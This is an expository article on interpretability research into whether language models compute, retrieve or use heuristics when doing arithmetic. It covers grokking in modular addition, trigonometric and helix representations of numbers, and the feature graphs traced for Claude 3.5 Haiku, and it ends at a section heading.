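# Internal signs of inference, retrieval and heuristic matching in language models

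## Inference, retrieval and heuristics inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given the text "36 + 59 =", it will almost certainly continue with 95. It could produce that answer in at least three ways.

The sum 36 + 59 may have appeared in the training text, perhaps many times, so that the model stores the answer, 95, and reproduces it. Or the model may have learned rules that each narrow the answer. One might be that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and another that a first number from 33 to 37 plus a second from 55 to 59 gives something in the nineties. Only 95 satisfies both rules. Or the model may run a procedure that works for any two numbers, like the one children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5.

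*Retrieval* means producing an answer that training stored in the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts) without deriving it from the question. A *heuristic* is a rule that fires on some feature of the input and favours certain answers, and it is right often but not always. The nineties rule above is right for 22 of the 25 pairs it covers. On 33 + 56 it would combine with a last-digit rule to give 99, and the right answer is 89. *Inference* means reaching an answer by computing intermediate results from the question, such as the carried 1, in a way that also works on cases absent from the training data. (Engineers also use "inference" for any running of a trained model, which is a different thing.)

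*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses different categories. It distinguishes memorisation, which reproduces training text almost word for word and fails when the wording changes, from "comprehension", which works by association and survives a paraphrase. In one example, which asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are, the association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option. The paper reserves "reasoning" for a search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the earlier steps found. A fixed routine for adding two-digit numbers does not meet this definition because it always takes the same steps. It still counts as inference in the sense above, which requires intermediate results but no search.

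### Why the categories overlap

School addition involves some retrieval, because most people simply remember that 6 and 9 make 15. The first model of IBM's 1620 computer, announced in 1959, had no ordinary adding circuitry and looked up every digit sum in a table of 100 digits in memory. Yet it could add long numbers whose sum nobody had stored, so the calculation as a whole was inference. The boundary between heuristics and inference is also gradual. If a model has enough rules that each cover some cases, together they may cover every case, and the outputs then match those of a general procedure. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" of roughly this kind.

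Experiments on memorisation also show this mixing. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined small language models trained on four-digit addition and two-step relational questions. Some of the training answers were deliberately wrong, and a model can reproduce those only by memorising them. When a model gave a memorised wrong answer, its general mechanism kept running, and the memorised answer depended on it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found both a two-step route and a shortcut active in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, on a single question.

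It seems better, then, to think of inference and recall as a spectrum. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explicitly places reasoning and memorisation at the two ends of a scale of how well a model copes with altered versions of familiar problems. A model can use both to produce an answer, and researchers then need to find out how much each contributed.

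### What a correct answer leaves open

Suppose one sealed box contains a list of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, with their answers, and another contains a pocket calculator. Both boxes give the correct answer to every sum on the list, so a tester who tries all 10,000 can't tell from the answers which box holds the calculator.

Testing a system on larger numbers helps distinguish calculation from retrieval, but only partly. A table of sums for every pair of numbers below 1,000 needs a million entries, which is feasible. A table for every pair of numbers of up to ten digits needs 10²⁰ entries, too many for storage of whole sums to be a serious explanation. But that conclusion applies only to the system as a whole. A system that adds ten-digit numbers by a procedure may still have stored the answer to 36 + 59, and may retrieve it when that sum comes up.

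In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines an extreme version of the lookup table. Programmers list every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour, a very large but finite set. A machine then searches the list for a conversation that begins with whatever the human has typed so far, and prints the next line. The machine would converse sensibly on any subject, but Block says it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers came up with every clever remark. Block holds that working this way rules out intelligence, though intelligent systems need not all work alike. Similarly, a model could add numbers by a method that no schoolchild uses and still be inferring.

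Hanoch Ben-Yami's reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), argues that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. That disagreement is about what should count as "intelligent", and it does not affect the narrower point that a lookup table and a procedure can give the same output for every input anyone tries while producing it in different ways.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used altered questions to try to distinguish reasoning from recall in models that sometimes gave the right answer to school mathematics problems before writing any working. The models may have worked out the answer silently, or the problem may have been in their training data, which researchers call contamination. If a model is recalling the answer, a small edit that changes the problem's meaning should leave its answer unchanged,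 while mere rewording may cause an error. If it is reasoning, its answer should change to fit the new meaning but stay the same when only the wording changes.

This test is sensible and should catch much rote recall, but a model using heuristics can pass it easily. If 59 is changed to 58 in the opening example, the last-digit rule gives 4 and the nineties rule still applies, so together they produce the correct answer, 94.

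### New theorems

Two mathematical results from 2026 show that language models can do more than repeat what they have read. OpenAI (2026) reported on May 20 that one of its general-purpose models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most experts believed the conjecture, so a model that had only recalled their opinion would have answered that it was true. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several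 independent checking programs had accepted it. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, as Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, so only the proof was new.

No model could have retrieved these results whole, but it is much less clear how the individual steps arose. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture uses tools that number theorists already knew well, and only their use on this problem was unexpected. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, who with others recognised very similar ideas in earlier papers that the model had not credited. So the model may have recalled the tools, and perhaps some of the idea, and inferred the rest. Outsiders could hardly check, since they saw only an edited version of its train of thought.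 The larger batch that OpenAI released in October 2026, with results on 372 open problems, is no easier to inspect. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts.

A model that finds a new proof by inference may well answer 36 + 59 from memory, as a mathematician might, so we can't tell from its proofs how it produces everyday answers.

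### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or short numbers, and represents each one by a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*, each with two main parts. *Attention* moves information between tokens, for example from "59" to the "=" sign, where the model has to produce the answer. The *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each token separately, using many simple units called neurons.

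Both parts add their output to the token's vector, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the *residual stream*. Leaving out some details, Hong and colleagues write it in one line:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the vector after layer *l*, and aₗ and mₗ are the contributions of that layer's attention and MLP. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. The values computed during a run are the model's *activations*. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed.

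The number of layers is also fixed, so one pass through them allows only a limited number of successive steps, however hard the question. Nwadike and colleagues argue that an open-ended search therefore needs a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer and can build on as it goes. They propose that evaluators judge these written steps. This works only to the extent that the steps match what the model computed, which should itself be tested by examining the model's internal computation.

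### Tools for reading and changing activations

An *internal signature* is a measurable difference, in a model's activations or weights, between answering from memory and answering by computation. Researchers use several tools to look for one.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to identify a property from a model's activations. For example, Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and token position to pick the answer to an arithmetic problem out of 1,000 candidates. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer and position, but the model may not use it.

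*AUROC* is a common measure of how well a signal separates two groups, such as recalled and computed answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher on the signal than a randomly chosen member of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means perfect separation.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with its output on "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the component carries information that affects the answer.

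*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, often by replacing its output with its average output over many inputs. One can also ablate a direction in the residual stream. If r is a unit vector along that direction, the activation h becomes h − (r·h)r, which removes the part of h along r and leaves the rest unchanged.

*Steering* instead adds a vector r to h, giving h + αr, where α sets the strength. To find r, Hong and colleagues averaged the activations on questions that call for reasoning and subtracted the average on questions that call for memory.

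### Four tests for an internal signature

At a minimum, a proposed signature should be readable, meaning that a probe or score can distinguish the two kinds of answer clearly better than chance on held-out examples.

The next test is whether changing the signal causes the answer to change in the way the explanation predicts. Damage alone is poor evidence, because a damaged model may fail for many reasons. The old IBM machine is a good standard for this test. Its users could make it add in base 8 by overwriting the table in memory, and it is hard to see how that could work if the sums came from anywhere else. It also helps to fix the prediction in advance, as Lindsey and colleagues did by labelling and grouping the internal features they had found before measuring the effects of altering them.

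*Surface confounds* are differences in wording, length or format that coincide with the difference under study. Hong and colleagues give "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?" as an example of a reasoning question and "What is the capital city of the USA?" as an example of a memory question. Only the first contains digits and brackets, so a probe could separate the two perfectly by detecting punctuation. The researchers were aware of this risk and checked whether the same direction worked across question formats, subjects and languages. The cleanest comparison would keep the question identical and vary only how the model gets the answer, for example by training one copy of a model on "36 + 59 = 95" and keeping that sum out of the other copy's training.

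Finally, the signal should also work on tasks and models other than those used to find it. This is a demanding test for current methods. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts in one model.

A signal that fails the causal test but passes the other three can still be used to detect the process behind it. However, it would not explain how the model reached its answer, and it can stop working as a detector when training breaks the link between the signal and that process.

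## A small network that learns modular addition

Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The inputs run from 0 to 112, so there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and a small network could store all the answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these questions and worked out from its weights how it answered the other 70%. This is still the clearest case of researchers distinguishing calculation from memorization inside a network.

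The network received each number as a separate symbol with no digits, so it couldn't use a last-digit rule, and new questions looked just like those from its training. If it had only memorised the training questions, its only shortcut would have been to ignore the order of the inputs, since 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 have the same answer. That would have let it answer about 30% of the new questions, but the trained network got nearly all of them right.

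### Grokking

The network soon answered every training question correctly, but it did badly on new ones for thousands of passes through the training data (epochs). Its accuracy on new questions reached nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported and named this delayed jump. In their most extreme example, division modulo 97, the network learned its training questions within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on new ones. On some tasks, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks in effect only memorised their training questions and failed to generalise, even when they trained on 95% of all possible questions.

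Nanda and colleagues trained with *weight decay*, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero and so favours solutions that need less total weight. Their networks did not grok without it or some similar constraint. Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay, however, so it isn't always necessary.

### The algorithm

If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding becomes rotating. A full turn leads back to the start, so the rotation ends at the remainder of the sum after division by 113. Nanda and colleagues found that their network does roughly this, on several circles at once.

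It begins by turning each input *a* into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number *k* is the frequency, meaning how many turns the numbers 0 to 112 make around the circle. This network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs according to identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

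sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These intermediate results make the process inference, and a lookup table would not need them. Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer *c* a score, a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) over the five frequencies *k*. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a+b−c is 0 or a multiple of 113, which happens only for the right answer.

A clock with five hours is small enough to check by hand. Take a = 3 and b = 4, so that the answer should be 7 − 5 = 2. At frequency 1 each hour is 72°, which puts 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°. The angles add up to 504°, or 144° after a full turn, and 144° is the position of 2. The scores, with both possible frequencies weighted equally, are:

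| Candidate c | cos(2π(7−c)/5) | cos(4π(7−c)/5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The second frequency widens the gap between the right answer and the closest wrong ones. This matters much more with 113 hours, where the closest wrong answers at any single frequency score 0.998 and the right one scores 1. Different wrong answers come close at each frequency, so adding the waves together makes the right answer stand out.

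### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

The output weights consist almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the weights' size. Ten matching directions in the MLP's activations closely follow cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which explain 93% to 98% of the variation along those directions.

They then tested whether the network depends on these directions. They measured *loss*, the quantity that training reduces, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, and the trained network's was 0.00000024. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. When they kept only those directions, loss fell to half the trained network's original value.

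They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from short trigonometric formulas. Accuracy did not change, and loss rose by only 3%. This is much better evidence for the explanation than damaging the network alone, because the explanation's formulas supplied most of the MLP's activations. Results were broadly similar for networks with other depths and other prime numbers.

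### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to measure how much each method contributed in saved versions of the network. To compute *restricted loss*, they kept only the parts of the scores that follow a+b at those frequencies. A low value means that the general circuit, the part of the network that does the trigonometry, can solve the task alone. To compute *excluded loss*, they removed the five frequencies and measured loss on the training questions. A low value means that the network can answer those questions without the general circuit, which here means from memory.

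| Epochs | Loss on training questions | Loss on new questions | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The general circuit grows between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, although the network's performance barely changes. The network increasingly relies on this circuit for questions whose answers it had already memorised. It still fails on new questions because, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the memorised solution adds noise that masks the general one. Weight decay then removes the memorised solution, and accuracy on new questions rises sharply.

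For the training questions, this comes close to the ideal comparison, because only the way the network gets to the answer changes.

However, the researchers could compute both measures only in hindsight, because they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to keep or remove. They also couldn't predict when the jump would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since explained part of the process for simpler two-layer networks. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the frequency that is strongest and best aligned at the start outgrows the others. The paper also divides the generalising period into two stages, both of which depend on weight decay.

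### Other ways to combine the waves

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in design can lead a network to learn a different algorithm. They fixed the attention so that it always weighted both inputs equally, which makes it hard for the network to multiply waves. This network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the line through 2 and 8, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint lies on. They call this method the Pizza, because the regions around the lines look like slices, and they call the one that adds angles the Clock.

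On a single circle, the Pizza cannot distinguish between the sums of pairs of opposite numbers. For example, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums, but their midpoints are all at the centre of the clock. In the formula for the score, an extra factor, |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, is zero for opposite numbers. The network compensates by using several circles, each with its own frequency, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. It got 32.8% of questions right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

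Later work disputes how different the two algorithms are. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared 703 trained networks of each of four designs. They concluded that transformers learn the Pizza's layout with either fixed or ordinary attention, and that the Clock does not arise in practice. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks without attention by many methods. Every method that led to grokking produced the Fourier algorithm (the general name for calculating with waves in this way), and none produced the Pizza. The two findings may be compatible, because Sager and colleagues fed in the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found a third layout, neither Clock nor Pizza, in networks of that kind.

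*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats all these solutions as versions of one procedure. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that the groups have in common. Described this way, the network closely resembles a set of heuristics that together cover every case, although what it does still counts as inference.

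These findings make a universal signature of inference less likely, even for one simple task, though they don't suggest that the networks are looking up answers. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained met their criterion for arranging the numbers in circles, and they left the others for future study. Sager and colleagues found that the same algorithm can occupy the equivalent of about 154 or about 254 of a layer's 256 neurons, depending on the training method. A detector that counted active neurons would therefore give different results for two networks running the same algorithm.

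### Memorised errors

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) replaced 35% of the training answers in modular addition with random ones to make memorisation easy to spot. Without weight decay, their network learned the wrong answers and still got nearly all new questions right. It used different neurons for memorisation and addition. Removing the neurons whose weights looked least like waves erased the memorised errors but left the network able to add, while removing the most wave-like neurons had the opposite effect.

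*Reason to Rote* found no such clear division in deeper networks. One experiment trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct sum is 5485). Even for these questions, the network at first gave the correct sum, which it had never been shown, and it learned the wrong answers only later, the reverse of the order in grokking.

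Once the network had memorised the errors, the researchers applied its final output step to earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens. One layer before the end, this gave the correct first digit for about half of the questions with wrong labels, and the memorised digit for only about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The network was apparently working out the true sum and then overriding it. For example, one influential neuron normally responds to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, but its activation had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18 on 3536 + 4028 alone, where the network had memorised 6108 instead of 7564. The researchers call such small exceptions to a general pattern "outlier heuristics".

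The other experiment used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data included the facts that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. When the researchers erased the information about the middle person, here Drew, from the residual stream, memorised wrong answers became much less likely, even though a network can memorise an answer without identifying that person. The effect was larger for correct answers to unseen questions.

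Depth may explain why the two studies disagree. Doshi and colleagues' main network has a single hidden layer, so no later layer could alter a finished result. The share of wrong answers was also much higher, which may have made separate storage worthwhile.

*Reason to Rote* creates a problem for simple detectors. A probe that finds the correct sum halfway through the network would suggest inference, even though the network outputs a memorised answer. Ablation can mislead in the same way, since removing Drew harms an answer the network did not infer. A better test would replace Drew with someone else and check whether the answer changes to that person's crush.

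### A memoriser that seems to learn abstractions

Grokking might suggest an easier test for large models, which is to check whether they learn general patterns before or after individual items. Jian and Manning (2026) tried this with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They tracked which words it predicted after verbs like "give" and "sell", and after verbs like "go" and "walk". Its predictions for the two classes became distinct about 50 training steps before its predictions for verbs within each class began to diverge. A simple word-counting program showed the opposite order, and Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 tended to learn abstractions first.

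Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, reproduced both orders with programs that can only memorise. Their main program keeps separate counts for each verb and shares nothing between verbs. It estimates the probability of a word after a given verb as

(count + k) / (n + kV)

where *n* is the number of words it has seen after that verb and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The number *k* sets how firmly the program holds to its starting assumption that all words are equally likely. When k was 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs came first in at least 98% of runs. When k was 1, differences between the classes came first in 70%.

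The two criteria explain this. Verbs pass the test for classes if they are closer to their own class than to the other, but they pass the test for individual verbs only if the distance between them exceeds a fixed threshold. A large k shrinks all the distances, so they take longer to reach the threshold, but it has much less effect on which distances are larger.

These programs are not neural networks and their data are artificial, so GPT-2 may still learn abstractions first. But the order in which two curves rise is not enough to show that it does. Nanda and colleagues' account of grokking is much more secure, because they produced their curves by removing or isolating a mechanism they had already identified.

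### Why this success is hard to repeat

Nanda and colleagues knew exactly which questions their network had been trained on, so they could be sure it had not stored the answers to the rest. The task also has a short, exact solution in trigonometry. Although some details are disputed, they could use that solution to decide what to look for in the weights and what to remove.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some closely related operations in modular arithmetic have no known analytical algorithm to compare a network with. In that paper, tracking grokking in addition and in multiplication also required different measures. Nanda and colleagues say that their own analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks trained on modular addition.

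A large language model uses the same weights for arithmetic, history and conversation, and outsiders rarely have a full list of its training data. Researchers have found similar waves in large models that do ordinary addition, but they usually can't tell whether a particular sum was in the training text.

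## How large language models add numbers

Large language models can get small sums right without writing any working. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, correctly added 97% of pairs of numbers up to 300. Three research groups have offered explanations that seem at first to conflict. One found many separate rules, and another found a rotation like the one in the small network for modular addition. The third found that the model estimates the size of the sum while separately looking up its last digit.

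### Neurons that follow simple rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models that had no special training in arithmetic. Each represents a number of up to three digits as a single token, at least up to 520, so it has to produce the whole answer at once. Their accuracy on numbers from 0 to 300 varied widely:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
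| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

(Division here ignores the remainder, so half of the division questions have the answer 0, which flatters the two weaker models.)

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" (Nikankin et al., 2024) used activation patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic. Three attention heads, which are separate units within the attention layers, copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the "=" sign. The MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer there. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer. About 200 neurons in each of those MLP layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer's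 neurons, were enough to answer arithmetic prompts correctly.

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Another responds to sums whose tens digit is 6, and another to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 after division by 5. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule of this kind. The criterion was fairly loose, since a rule had to fit only 60% of the questions that activated the neuron most strongly.

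Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Its effect on the score of a candidate answer *c* is therefore a product, and the effects of all the neurons add up:

score(c) = Σₙ aₙ · vₙ(c)

Here aₙ is the activation of neuron *n* on this question, and vₙ(c) is how much the neuron's vector raises the score of *c*. No single neuron has to identify the answer. For example, three rules might apply to 226 − 68. The first raises the scores of the 31 candidates from 150 to 180. The second raises the scores of candidates ending in 8, including 158, 168 and 178. The third raises the scores of candidates that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Only 158 fits all three rules, so it gets the highest score.

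To test this explanation, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on questions that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other questions. It didn't fall to zero because other rules still favoured the right answer, and because some neurons fail to respond to questions that fit their rule. In a second experiment, the researchers worked out which rules should apply to a given question and switched off neurons for all of those rules together. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

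These experiments correctly predict which questions will suffer, but they don't show that changing a rule makes the model give a particular different answer.

Pythia's developers published versions of the model saved throughout its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also look for something like grokking. They found that the rules built up gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000, and saw no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier method. However, they didn't look at versions from before step 23,000, when the model was still bad at arithmetic.

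### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began by studying how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. GPT-J and Pythia probably did much better than in the table above because the numbers were smaller and the prompts included instructions.

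GPT-J's activations for a number contain a part that grows steadily with the number and parts that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. A point that circles while moving steadily in one direction traces a helix, like a spiral staircase, and their formula combines four circles with one straight line:

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

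The list in brackets has nine entries, and C is a matrix that they fitted to the model's activations.

They tested the formula by replacing the activation for the first number with one for a different number and measuring how much this raised the score of the new correct answer. The real activation raised it by 8.34, and one calculated from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain why the formula works.

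The helix worked less well on some other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, it had 66% of the effect of the real activation. On three of the five other tasks, a standard statistical compression of the activations did better, which suggests that the models also represent numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where 5 is. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. All four periods divide 100, so 195 has the same position as 95 on every circle. The model needs something else, such as the straight part of the helix, to tell them apart.

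In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with combinations of waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, but they suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities, as the small network for modular addition does.

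The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. The evidence for how these models represent numbers before and after adding them is therefore good, but the evidence that they add by rotation is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses.

### Estimating the size and looking up the last digit

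Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They used an *attribution graph*, a diagram showing which internal features influenced which others in producing an output. The features come from an approximate copy of the model, and many of them stand for something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 9".

The graph contains two main routes. On the first, features for the rough size of each number lead to a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which leads to one for "a sum near 92". On the second, features for the last digits lead to a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to one for "a sum ending in 5". The answer is 95 because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

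This method has no separate step for carrying the 1, because the estimate is of the whole sum and so already includes the carry. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is always enough to pick the right sum. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, however, its explanation included a step for carrying the 1.

Anthropic's researchers tested the two routes by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, taking the 9 from the size estimate and the 8 from 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same logic 6 + 6 should have made it 92. The routes seem to be separate, but the researchers could not always predict the wrong answer.

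The model needs the intermediate lookup step because no simple feature can go straight from two digits to "the sum is 15". A simple feature adds a contribution from each digit and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose that one feature is active for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The pairs 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also pass the threshold, even though neither sums to 15. The model therefore has to recognise particular pairs of digits first and then combine the results.

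### Addition in citations, tables and dates

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when the model was predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

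The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations that each lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One started at 6 minutes past the hour, so the model predicted that it would end at 45 minutes past. The feature was also active in a table of costs that rose by nearly the same amount each month. Since the citation contains no plus or equals sign, the feature can't simply be a response to how people write sums.

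The model can also use the result of an addition in a longer calculation. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", it correctly answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but they also activated features that used the 9 in the multiplication.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared how three Llama 3 models do arithmetic written as ordinary sums, word problems and Python code. They found a set of neurons that were important in all three formats. When a model answered a question correctly in one format but not in another, they copied the activations of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

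That result may show only that the copied activations carried the finished answer across, since they came from the half of the model in which a probe can read that answer. It is also unclear how far each neuron does the same job in every format. In the largest model, Naganna and colleagues assigned only 31% of the common neurons exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, although the sets overlapped a good deal.

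The 2026 paper *Arithmetic in the Wild* found stronger evidence of reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. It reports that the model adds hours, days and months with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, then converts the result. To find the month six months after August, for example, the model would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. The network trained on addition modulo 113 had no such intermediate total.

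### Whether the three accounts conflict

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a specific algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues conclude that there isn't one. Both groups examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

A neuron can detect a particular digit or range of sums by becoming active only when a periodic function of the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose that a neuron receives cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where *s* is the sum. This equals 1 when *s* ends in 5, and about 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6. If the neuron is active only above 0.9, it is active only for sums that end in 5. A second neuron that receives cos(2π(s − 92)/100) and is active only above 0.95 responds to sums from 87 to 97, and to the same range in each later hundred. Among sums below 100, only 95 activates both neurons.

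In this example, the helix describes how the model represents the numbers, the rules describe what the neurons do with them, and the attribution graph shows how the results combine for one sum. This is consistent with earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, who found, according to *Close enough?* (2026), that models use slow waves to approximate the size of an answer and fast waves to work out remainders.

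The accounts don't match completely, though. Some of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found across the four operations are for remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, which don't correspond to any of the helix's four periods. They also found neurons that respond when the two numbers are identical and, in subtraction, favour the answer 0. The helix is probably the basis for many of the rules, but not all of them.

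Waves alone are also poor evidence that a model adds by rotation. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models can represent a concept in similar ways but use those representations in fundamentally different ways. It also cites work showing that months and years form similar curved patterns in word2vec, an older method that learns from which words occur near each other and does no arithmetic. The patching experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for the helix account than the pattern itself.

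### Longer numbers

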